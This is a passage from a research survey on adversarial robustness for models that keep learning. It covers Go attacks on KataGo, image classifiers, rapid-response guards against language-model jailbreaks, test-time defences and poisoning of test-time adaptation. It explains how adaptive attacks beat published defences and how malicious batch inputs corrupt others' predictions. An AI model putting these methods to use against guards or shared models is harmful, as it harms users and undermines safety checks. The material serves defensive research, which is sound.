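| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Tseng's group trained the last two attackers separately, each starting from the May 2023 attacker. They report that the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. The win rate depends on how much KataGo searches, but even at 65,536 visits the May 2024 version lost more than half its games.

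The retraining did stop each attack it targeted. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the December attacker and from a new kind of attack. By May, the December attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. This improvement came faster than the first, which took several hundred million training steps. Training on one version of the attack may therefore have helped KataGo learn the next more easily, but it still needed examples of the next version to recognise it.

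Tseng and colleagues found the new kind of attack by starting from an early copy of the attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. This attacker learned to make KataGo give away two stones in a position where KataGo needed to capture one back but couldn't, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more. Wu found that older versions of KataGo also misjudged these positions, so the weakness probably existed before the retraining.

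In May 2024, Wu also began releasing larger networks. Tseng's group did not attack these, so their results may not apply to newer versions of KataGo.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training used few attack positions because its main purpose was to improve ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran a more intensive experiment, starting with the 2022 KataGo as the defender and the original attacker as its opponent. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender until its results stopped improving, then froze it and trained the attacker against it. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

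At 256 visits, each defender soon beat the attacker it was training against more than 95% of the time, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But in every round, the next attacker found another version of the cyclic attack that worked, at least when the defender searched little. The ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. According to Tseng's group, it used 26% as much total compute as the final defender.

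The attacks differed mainly in the shape and size of the group inside the ring. One attacker built a very large group, others built small ones, and the last tended to build a compact diamond. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the defender had to learn each one separately.

The retraining also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defender, although the defender was still stronger than any human.

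An attacker that had trained against every earlier defender may have had an unfair advantage, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers against only the final defender. The first won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but 4% when it used 4,096, and the second won 91% and 5%. The researchers estimate that recent KataGo networks are superhuman from about 64 visits, so both attackers could beat a very strong program. But they rarely won when it searched more, and both had stopped improving.

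At high search, the nine rounds made new weaknesses harder to find, but the ninth attacker shows that they still existed. We can't tell from the experiment how much harder, because progress in this kind of training is erratic. The original attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. At low search, the defence gained little. The first of the separate attackers was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

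### Why the weakness kept coming back

One explanation was that KataGo is a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that it might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng's group trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. A fine-tuned cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers accept that a much deeper transformer might do better, but theirs also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, which requires less long-range comparison.

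They now think the most likely cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Its only opponent has the same strengths and blind spots, so training does little to push it toward strategies that would exploit them. A faulty rule for judging whether a group is safe can persist as long as it works in the positions that self-play produces. It resembles a non-robust feature because it predicts the right answer in training and fails when an opponent exploits it.

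As the transformer program trained through more self-play, it became a stronger player but also more vulnerable to the original attacker. This suggests that a system that keeps learning after deployment may not become more robust unless its experience includes examples of attacks.

Training on attack positions did change what KataGo's network computed. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a position with a ring and on a nearly identical one where a single stone broke the ring. The activations differed most in a few channels of one layer, and the training had changed those same channels. The training seems to have affected the relevant part of the network, but it did not produce a general concept of a ring.

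Tseng's group concludes that the defences did not generalise efficiently from one attack to the next and that the training games were not varied enough. Because defending against any fixed attack took little compute, they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust. They also suggest, but did not test, updating the defender while the attacker is still learning, so that the attacker has no fixed opponent to practise on. With a public program like KataGo, an attacker could still download one version and practise on it offline.

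### New kinds of attack on images

A deployed image classifier may face new kinds of attack as well as new examples of old ones. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to four attacks, one at a time. They first trained it against perturbations within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. They then introduced a spatial attack, which slightly distorts the image's shape, followed by perturbations within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and finally an attack that shifts the colours.

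Training on only the newest attack caused severe forgetting. Robust accuracy against the $L_2$ attack fell from 69.70% to 45.45% after training on the spatial attack. Training on the $L_\infty$ attack then raised accuracy against the $L_2$ attack to 70.53%, but reduced it against the spatial attack from 54.50% to 11.17%. Apparently the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, which both change pixel values separately, are similar enough that training on one helps against the other, while the spatial attack is too different from them. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports the same kind of forgetting over a sequence of attacks.

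One remedy is to replay earlier attacks, choosing those that cause more errors more often. Dai and colleagues combined this with a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's class scores:

$$\lambda \max_{x' \in C(x)} \|f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)\|_2$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of images that the attack can produce from $x$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. They justify it with a theorem about two attacks. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ be the network's average losses under each attack, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the largest distances that each can move the class scores, averaged over the images. Apart from a small sampling error,

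$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; M\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores. If neither attack can move the scores much, a network that resists one should also resist the other. But training can only reduce $d$ directly for attacks that the defender already knows, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will also fall for a new one.

In the table, the last column counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks.

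| Training so far | $L_2$ | Spatial | $L_\infty$ | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ only | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| $L_2$ only, with penalty | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% |
| Then spatial, with replay and penalty | 59.18% | 65.14% | 15.36% | 63.31% | 15.29% |
| All four in sequence, newest attack only | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
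| All four in sequence, with replay | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
| All four in sequence, with replay and penalty | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

Without the penalty, updating the model raised its accuracy under all four attacks from 1.24% to 29.44%. With the penalty, the classifier already scored 31.27% when it had been trained on only one of the attacks, and three rounds of updates added less than four points. The first update halved the score because training on the spatial attack reduced robustness to $L_\infty$ perturbations, which the defender had not yet encountered. In this experiment, a developer who used the penalty and then froze the model would have lost little accuracy.

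The penalty's benefit for unseen attacks was much smaller in a wider test. Dai's group took networks trained on a single attack and tested them against twelve kinds. Without a penalty, the networks classified about 1% of images correctly under all twelve. The best of several penalties, which used random noise, raised this to 8.36%. Resistance to a few unfamiliar attacks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will resist the next one.

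Updating a network is faster than training one from scratch. Each update with replay and the penalty took about three hours, while the most robust network trained from scratch on all four attacks took 61 hours and scored 37.44% under all four. But on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) reports more encouraging results for a system that adapts to each new attack from a few examples. The system's performance levels off as the number of attacks grows, and the paper suggests that such a defence could last once it has learned from enough different attacks. But these were existing attacks, so the results don't show how the system would perform against one designed specifically to defeat it.

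### Rapid response from a single example

The strongest evidence that a defence can generalise from very few examples comes from language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide harmful material it was trained to refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) leaves the main model unchanged and updates a guard, a separate language model that checks each prompt before the main model answers.

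For each of six types of jailbreak, the defender sees one or a few successful examples. Another language model then tries up to 1,000 times to write similar prompts for other harmful requests. The defender trains the guard on these prompts and on harmless ones.

After being updated with one example of each attack type, the guard reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same type by 99.6%, averaged over three main models. Peng and colleagues also tested unseen variants, such as a jailbreak that disguised the request differently, and the guard reduced the success rate of these by 93.6%. It blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

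Most of the improvement came from the generated prompts. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting familiar and unseen variants together. When it trained on the full set of generated prompts, about 1.3% succeeded. This partly answers the objection that networks need too many examples to learn from one mistake, since another model can supply the extra examples. KataGo similarly played many training games from each attack position.

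These results come from tests run after the defender had learned from an attack but before the attacker had adapted. The defence in the Go experiments looked most successful at the same stage, when the attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, but a newly trained attacker then succeeded again. Peng's unseen variants came from a list fixed in advance, and nobody designed them by probing the updated guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it. The guard also had an example of every type of jailbreak in the test, so the study doesn't show how it would handle a completely new type.

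The method also depends on noticing successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect harmful answers afterwards, even if it cannot detect them as the model writes them. They consider rapid response most suitable when each failure does little damage. If a single harmful answer could cause a disaster, patching the model afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

### What the next attack costs

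Retraining deters an attacker only if each fix makes the next attack harder to find. If the effort required doubles with every fix, it is about a thousand times greater after ten fixes, and most attackers will have given up. If it stays the same, anyone who thought the first attack was worth the effort can keep finding new ones, and the defender has to keep retraining.

In Go, training defenders took much less compute than training attackers. Over the nine rounds, Tseng's group used 282 GPU-days for defenders and 5,114 for attackers, about 18 times as much. In the last round, the figures were 85 and 1,005. The percentages quoted earlier give the opposite impression because they compare the attack's compute with much more than the compute used for the fix. In the 26% figure, the defender's total includes KataGo's original training and the training of earlier attackers. The 8% figure appears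 to use all of KataGo's training since December 2022, almost all of it on ordinary games.

But a defender can fix an attack with little effort only after somebody has found it. Tseng's group had to develop the attackers that its defenders trained against. A developer who waits for real attacks avoids that work, but an attacker can then repeat each successful attack until the developer fixes it.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, says that new attacks took more compute to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo, but it's unclear whether the compute needed kept rising. In the nine-round experiment, the first two attackers learned to compete with defenders using 1,024 visits after 238 and 439 GPU-days of further training. The ninth attacker reached only 512 visits after 1,005 GPU-days, though it had to win more often before moving on to harder opponents. This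 suggests that the compute needed rose by a few times over nine rounds, far less than if it had doubled each round. Against KataGo's official versions, the further training needed fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 293. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December 2023 attacker trained inefficiently, so the fall does not necessarily mean that KataGo became easier to beat.

Updating an image classifier gives the defender even less protection of this kind. An update can reduce the share of attacks that succeed, but it hardly changes how much work an attempt takes for an attacker who has the new weights.

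Peng's experiment on language models measured how far a fix generalises, but not how hard the next attack would be to find. Researchers could test this by giving attackers the same limit on attempts before and after each update to the guard, and recording how many they need to find a working jailbreak. If that number rose steeply over several updates, rapid response would be making new attacks much harder to find, which retraining has not yet achieved in Go.

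## Whether adapting to each input at test time works as a defence

A test-time defence adjusts the network or the image after an input arrives and before the network answers, whereas retraining corrects a model after an attack has succeeded. The attacker therefore faces a model that changes with every attempt. Designers of these defences have reported very large gains in robust accuracy, but most of the gains shrank or disappeared when other researchers attacked the defences more carefully.

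### How Dent adapts to a batch

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, introduced Dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation. It needs no labels and works with networks that other people have already trained. Dent uses the entropy formula that Bereska and colleagues applied to a layer's features, but applies it to the class probabilities, where it measures how undecided a prediction is. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, while 95% cat and 5% dog has an entropy of 0.20. Dent lowers the entropy by changing the network's batch normalisation layers, which bring each unit's activations to a standard range, multiply them by a learned scale and add a learned shift. The scales and shifts are a small share of all the weights. The procedure is as follows:

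1. Take a batch of 128 images and compute the network's predictions.
2. Re-estimate the mean and variance of the activations from this batch.
3. Compute the gradient of the entropy with respect to the scales and shifts, and move them a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat for up to 30 steps, then output the adapted network's predictions.
5. Restore the original scales and shifts before the next batch arrives.

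A stronger version, dent+, gives every image its own scales and shifts and needs only six steps. Dent can also blur the images slightly and tune the amount of blur in the same way.

Wang's group expected Dent to defeat gradient attacks because the attacker's gradient is always out of date. The attacker computes each step on the network as it adapted to the previous version of the image, and Dent adapts again when the new version arrives. The group calls this a last-move advantage, and Goodfellow similarly remarked that the defender usually wins if the attacker moves first. Lower entropy should also move predictions away from the decision boundary that the attacker is trying to cross.

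The reported gains were large. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Dent raised one adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 74.7%, and dent+ raised it to 82.3%. A weaker network improved from 41.4% to 47.6% with Dent and 64.4% with dent+. Dent also raised an undefended network from 8.8% to 45.4% under a much smaller budget of 1.5/255, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. Ten steps of adaptation took about 26 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

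There are two reasons to doubt that Dent gains an advantage by moving last. First, it restores the original weights after each batch and uses no randomness, so the same batch always gets the same answers. The procedure is complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can run it privately before choosing what to send. Second, because Dent restores the weights, it keeps nothing it learns from an attack.

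The other reason is that entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If an attack has made the network 55% confident that a cat is a dog, the most direct way to lower the entropy is to become more confident in "dog". Dent can still correct such a mistake, because changing the scales and shifts alters the whole network and may return an image just across the decision boundary to the correct side, though probably not an image far across it.

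Wang and colleagues tested attacks designed for Dent. In one, they computed perturbations against the frozen network and then applied them to the network with Dent. A network with no defence other than Dent kept 82.5% accuracy under this attack, but only 21.2% when they ran AutoAttack on Dent directly.

### Nine defences measured again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine recent defences and compared each with the frozen network it was built on. Seven adjust the image, and two work on the network's internal activations. None updates the network's weights. The paper mentions Dent only in a list of further defences.

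The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or 2/255 in the second row. The earlier figure in that row comes from Croce's reproduction, because the designers' own figure was 50%.

| What the defence does at test time | Computing time | Earlier figure | Croce and colleagues | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets features settle into a stable state | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
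| Adds corrections to the activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Perturbs the image against every class at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Perturbs the image to favour the network's first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adjusts the image until altered copies get similar predictions | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Moves the image one step towards what a second network judges clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
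| Does the same in about ten steps | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Adjusts the image by comparing it with other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Five of the frozen networks were already robust. Adaptation made four of them worse by 1 to 5.5 points and left the fifth unchanged. The other four networks had little or no robustness before adaptation. The only substantial gain among these came from the generative model, which raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%. That is still well below what adversarial training achieves without extra computation at test time.

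The clearest example of an illusory gain is the defence that adjusts each image to make the network more confident in the label it first gave that image. Apart from rare numerical errors, this can't change the label, so it can't make the network more robust. But it makes the loss almost flat around each image, so the apparent gain is gradient masking. When Croce's group used an attack that relies only on the final label, the defended and frozen networks both scored 66.6%.

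Researchers measured several of the other gains by computing attacks against the frozen network and then testing the defended network on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image if it can't fool the network. If the frozen network resists attacks on 54% of the images, more than half of the "attacked" images are therefore unmodified, and classifying them correctly counts as a success for the defence. AutoAttack also stops improving a perturbation once the label changes, so the successful images may lie only just across the boundary, where almost any adjustment can undo the attack. For the first defence in the table, this method gave an accuracy of 60.9%, apparently 7 points better than the frozen network. When Croce's group instead used the perturbations with the highest loss, including those that had failed to fool the frozen network, accuracy was 52.2%.

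Attacking the complete defence is harder because its optimisation steps may have no usable gradient. Croce's group ran each defence in full to get its answer, but often computed the gradient as if the adjustment had left the image unchanged. They averaged the gradient over many runs for defences with randomness. For the defence that compares altered copies, they averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, so the attack pushed every stage of the adjustment towards a mistake.

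Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising. They suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more. They also recommend always checking a defence against its own frozen network, which would have exposed most of the problems in the table.

### Attacks on defences that change the weights

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested defences that do update weights, including dent+. The attacker's problem is circular, because the model depends on the attacked images. If $\Gamma(U)$ is the model that the defence produces from a set of attacked images $U$, the attacker has to solve

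$$\max_{U}\; L\big(\Gamma(U),\, U\big)$$

Because the defence adapts the model to its input, a set of images that fools the current model may change it into one they no longer fool. Chen's group therefore looked for images that fool many possible models at once. They attacked the frozen network, ran the defence on the resulting images to get an adapted network, and then attacked both networks together. They repeated these steps, adding each newly adapted network to the set under attack. The method relies on images that fool the known networks also fooling the next one.

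They tested dent+ on seven adversarially trained networks. The middle column shows the accuracy of one of them, which scored 57.3% when frozen. The last column shows the change in accuracy from the frozen network across all seven.

| Attack on dent+ | Robust accuracy, one network | Change from frozen, seven networks |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, run directly on dent+ | 80.1% | +20.8 to +27.3 points |
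| AutoAttack, computed on the frozen network | 61.7% | +4.4 to +7.7 points |
| Strongest of the new attacks | 58.4% | −0.6 to +2.4 points |
| Strongest attack, with images sorted by class | 51.8% | −7.7 to −2.5 points |

Nearly all of the gain disappeared, and the circular problem mattered little for Dent. An ordinary PGD attack on the frozen network did about as well as the attack on many models, provided it kept the perturbation that made the network most confident in a wrong answer. This fits the weakness of entropy as an objective, since lowering the entropy of a confident wrong prediction only reinforces it.

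In the last row, the attacker collected up to 256 images, perturbed them and sent them to the defence in order of class. Dent+ includes a term that rewards spreading predictions over many classes within a batch. When a batch contains only some of the classes, this term probably pushes correct predictions towards absent classes. Adapting the network then makes it less robust than leaving it frozen.

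Another defence in the study, runtime masking and cleansing, is closer to continual learning because it keeps its updated weights from one input to the next. For each test image, it finds the 1,024 most similar images in a store of clean and adversarial training examples, trains the network on them, and then classifies the test image. With an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the defence had 94.2% accuracy against AutoAttack examples computed on the frozen network, but 8.0% against the new attack. With an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell to 39.6%, lower than the 44.3% the same network scored when frozen. The attacker in these tests knew the method but could not see the defender's updated weights or random choices.

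Chen and colleagues also found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.29% to 54.12% when they adversarially trained a new network from scratch after the attacked images arrived. The training involved random choices that the attacker could not know in advance. The researchers built the attack against ten networks trained the same way, but it transferred only partly to the new one.

The test images apparently played no part in this retraining, so the improvement came from keeping the new weights secret rather than from learning about the attack. The result supports the part of Goodfellow's argument about unpredictability. But the defence requires a full round of adversarial training for every batch, which few services could manage, and an attacker who obtained the new weights could attack them directly.

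### Guarantees for a learner that sees the test inputs first

Test inputs can still help a defender, despite Dent's failure. In transductive learning, the learner receives all the unlabelled test inputs before it has to label any of them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that seeing the inputs first can protect a learner against any test inputs, not just small perturbations, if it may also refuse to answer.

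Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled data. It then searches for another classifier $c$ of the same kind that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, it refuses to classify any input on which the two disagree, and searches again. It stops when it can't find another.

The proof relies on the true labelling rule being one of the classifiers that the search considers. If $h$ were still wrong on many of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would agree with $h$ on the training data and disagree on those inputs, so the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it should reject few genuine test inputs, which come from the same source as the training data.

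Suppose there are $N$ training examples and $N$ test inputs. With probability at least $1-q$, wrong answers make up at most a share $\eta$ of the test inputs, and the algorithm rejects at most the same share of genuine ones, where

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\log_2 2N} \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of the chosen kind can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible those classifiers are. With $d = 10$ and 100,000 examples, $\eta$ is about 6%.

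This result covers an attack in which someone finds one input that $h$ misclassifies and sends it repeatedly. A classifier that differs from $h$ only around that input would agree with $h$ on the training data but disagree on many test inputs, so Rejectron would reject the repeats. A frozen classifier that processes each input separately cannot detect the repetition. In an experiment with handwritten letters, a simple variant of Rejectron rejected mostly the repeated mistakes and still classified accurately.

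The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- The true labelling rule must belong to the chosen kind of classifier and stay the same after training.
- The learner must be able to find the best classifier of that kind for any set of labels, which nobody knows how to guarantee for deep networks.
- The learner must see the test inputs together and be free to reject as many attacked ones as necessary.
- The number of examples must be large compared with the VC dimension.

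The last condition is the hardest to meet for image classifiers. If a small network with a million weights has a VC dimension of about a million, getting $\eta$ down to 10% would take roughly 7 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of classifier, no algorithm can succeed with far fewer of either.

Chen's group tested a version of the algorithm that ignores the training labels, using a deep network and photographs of traffic signs. It worked against PGD but did not reject perturbations from a different attack. It also rejected every image the group had brightened slightly, although the underlying classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly. The network did not meet the theorem's conditions, so these failures don't contradict the theorem.

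*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) gives a related result for bounded perturbations, without relying on refusal. The learner looks for a classifier that labels the training inputs correctly and gives one label to the entire neighbourhood of each training and test input. The original of each attacked image lies in the attacked image's neighbourhood, so both get the same label. For photographs, finding such a classifier is most of the unsolved problem.

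### Remembering earlier queries

A defender can also use past inputs without changing the network, as Goodfellow's memorisation defence does. An attacker with only query access usually starts from one image and sends thousands of slightly different versions to see how the network's answers change. Instead of judging each image separately, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes keeping a buffer of recent queries and raising an alarm when a new one is too similar to the others.

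A loose similarity threshold catches more attacks but also flags harmless users, such as someone who uploads ten photographs of the same cake. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Later work, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), found ways around these defences. A query memory also can't detect an attacker who builds the perturbation on a substitute model and sends only the finished image, so the 2019 proposal combines it with a separate defence against transfer attacks.

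### Recent test-time defences and longer reasoning

Recent image defences mostly correct the input or its representation and leave the weights unchanged. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) adjusts the image, using the low entropy it finds in adversarial examples from different attacks. If attacked images already produce low-entropy predictions, Dent's objective has little left to correct. *ATAC* (2025) protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by checking how CLIP's internal representation of an image shifts when the image is altered in harmless ways. The paper tests this defence more severely than designers usually tested their own work in 2021, using two attacks that have full access to the defence. One of them deliberately triggers the correction in order to misuse it.

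Developers can also give a reasoning language model more computation at test time by letting it write more intermediate steps before its answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, although some attacks did not become less effective. The models' weights stayed fixed, so these results show a benefit from longer computation but are not evidence about continual learning.

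Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only if the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, making it longer made the models consistently less robust. One reason may be that each extra step is another chance to reveal something harmful. If each step had a 0.1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, 100 steps would reveal something harmful about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63%.

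Extra reasoning also seems to supplement existing robustness more than replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it helps most when the model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training, and that model size does not explain the difference. The paper recommends training on attacked data first to make the extra reasoning more effective. In Croce's results on images, however, adaptation added nothing to networks that were already robust.

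Test-time training changes a language model's weights, often to improve performance on the current task. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) finds that this gives attackers a way to weaken the model's safety training. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar danger for models that adapt to a stream of unlabelled inputs, some of which an attacker can supply.

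## How attackers can corrupt models that learn from a stream

If a classifier learns from the inputs it receives, one attacker's images can change the answers everybody gets afterwards. The attacker can then cause mistakes on photographs they never touched, which evasion alone cannot do.

### A running average under attack

Suppose a system describes each image by a single number and assigns it to the class with the nearer average. Real cats lie between −1 and 1 and average 0, while dogs average 10, so the boundary is at 5. Whenever an image labelled "cat" arrives with value $x$, the system moves its cat average $m$ a hundredth of the way towards it:

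$$m \leftarrow m + 0.01\,(x - m)$$

An attacker now supplies one in ten of the images labelled "cat", all with the value 60. The cat average drifts towards 0.1 × 60 = 6, and the boundary moves from 5 towards 8. The label of any image between 5 and 8 changes from "dog" to "cat", no matter who sends it.

The developer can cap each update by treating any image more than 2 from the current average as if it were exactly 2 away. The attacker's pull is then 0.1 × 2 and the real cats' pull in the other direction is 0.9$m$, so the average $m$ settles at about 0.22. The table gives the expected averages, including for a case where there is no attacker but the images of real cats change, perhaps because of a new camera.

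| Situation | Cat average after 100 updates | Cat average in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no cap | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Attack, with cap | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Real cats move to 6, no cap | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Real cats move to 6, with cap | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The cap greatly reduces the damage, but it also makes the system slower to follow a real change. Without the cap, the attack and the real change move the average in exactly the same way, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it. Smaller steps would only delay the drift, because the average would still end up at 6.

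### Malicious images in a shared batch

Test-time adaptation creates this risk even though it uses no labels. Many methods, including Dent, re-estimate the mean and variance of each unit's activations from the current batch, so every image in the batch affects how the network processes the others.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, exploited this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet photographs corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and the like. In each trial, they picked one image from a batch of 200 and a wrong label for it. They left that image unchanged and designed other images in the batch to make the network give it that label. The table shows how often this worked against a method that only re-estimates the statistics, and against TENT, which also adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions.

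| Corrupted images | Malicious share of the batch | Success, statistics only | Success, TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 25.87% | 23.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 55.47% | 45.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 92.80% | 83.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 46.80% | 26.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 93.73% | 72.80% |
| ImageNet | 2.5% | 80.80% | 75.73% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 99.47% | 98.67% |

Attackers can also try to worsen the model's predictions for everyone. For the method that only re-estimates the statistics, making 10% of each ImageNet batch malicious raised the error rate on the untouched images from 47.79% to 79.03%. A stealthier version of the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about two percentage points.

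In most of these tests, the malicious images could look like anything. When changes were limited to 8/255, the attacker needed to control 16% of an ImageNet batch to succeed nearly every time. The attacker also knew the model's current weights and could see the other users' images, as a malicious employee might. The main attack worked only through the batch statistics, which the next batch replaces. These results therefore show that one user can disrupt another's answers, but not that the damage lasts.

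### Attackers who know less

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, tested a less powerful attacker. This attacker has the original weights, which are often public, but not the updated ones. They see only their own images and the model's answers to them, and they have to attack while other people are using the service. They also can't probe a fixed model with many variants of an image, because each query changes the model.

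The table gives error rates on other people's images, which Su's group had severely corrupted. The attacked columns show the error rates under the attack that did the most damage to each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 43.81% | 43.81% | 82.08% | 82.08% |
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% | 63.49% | 78.03% |
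| SAR | 18.94% | 26.80% | 61.26% | 72.58% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.34% | 63.02% | 68.83% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 19.12% | 53.42% | 59.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack makes TENT much less accurate than the frozen network, but CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over many updates, still make fewer than half as many errors as the frozen network. On ImageNet, even TENT does slightly better under attack than the frozen network. In most of these cases, freezing the network would have reduced accuracy more than the attack did. This depends on the inputs having changed a great deal since training, because otherwise freezing loses little accuracy.

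Hiding the current weights gave little protection. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the average error rate of three adaptation methods was 27.7% when the attacker relied on the original weights and 45.5% when the attacker had the current ones. An attacker who trained a private copy of the model to match its answers raised the error rate to 42.0%. This result counts against Goodfellow's hope that a changing model would soon leave an attacker's copy out of date.

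### Limiting and screening the updates

One remedy is to use batch statistics that a few inputs can't distort. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with the median. An attacker who raises one of 200 values by $L$ raises the mean by $L/200$, so a large enough $L$ can move the mean any distance. The median stays within the range of the unaltered values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of all the values. Using the median made seven adaptation methods more robust on the three corrupted datasets, with little loss of accuracy when there was no attack.

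The protection is incomplete because the method still measures the spread of the activations by their mean squared distance from the median, and one extreme value can inflate that mean. Park and colleagues also tried a measure of spread based on medians, which resisted attacks well but reduced ordinary accuracy too much.

Wu and colleagues instead mixed the batch statistics with those from the original training data, which the attacker can't influence. When a tenth of each ImageNet batch was malicious, giving the training statistics a weight of 60% and starting from an adversarially trained network reduced the attack's success rate to about 20%. They warn that an attacker who supplies more images may still succeed.

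Developers can also stop a network from learning on suspicious inputs. Several methods skip inputs when the network's prediction is too uncertain, but malicious images often produce confident predictions. In Park and colleagues' tests, malicious images made up 20% of each batch and at least 15% of the inputs that passed the filters.

Su and colleagues measured what each safeguard adds, using two attacks on CIFAR-10. One makes the network's predictions uncertain, and the other makes them confidently wrong.

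| Safeguards added to entropy minimisation | Error rate, uncertain predictions | Error rate, confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| Skip uncertain inputs | 35.86% | 46.24% |
| Also require similar predictions for altered copies | 20.05% | 24.01% |
| Also average the weights slowly | 19.76% | 20.22% |

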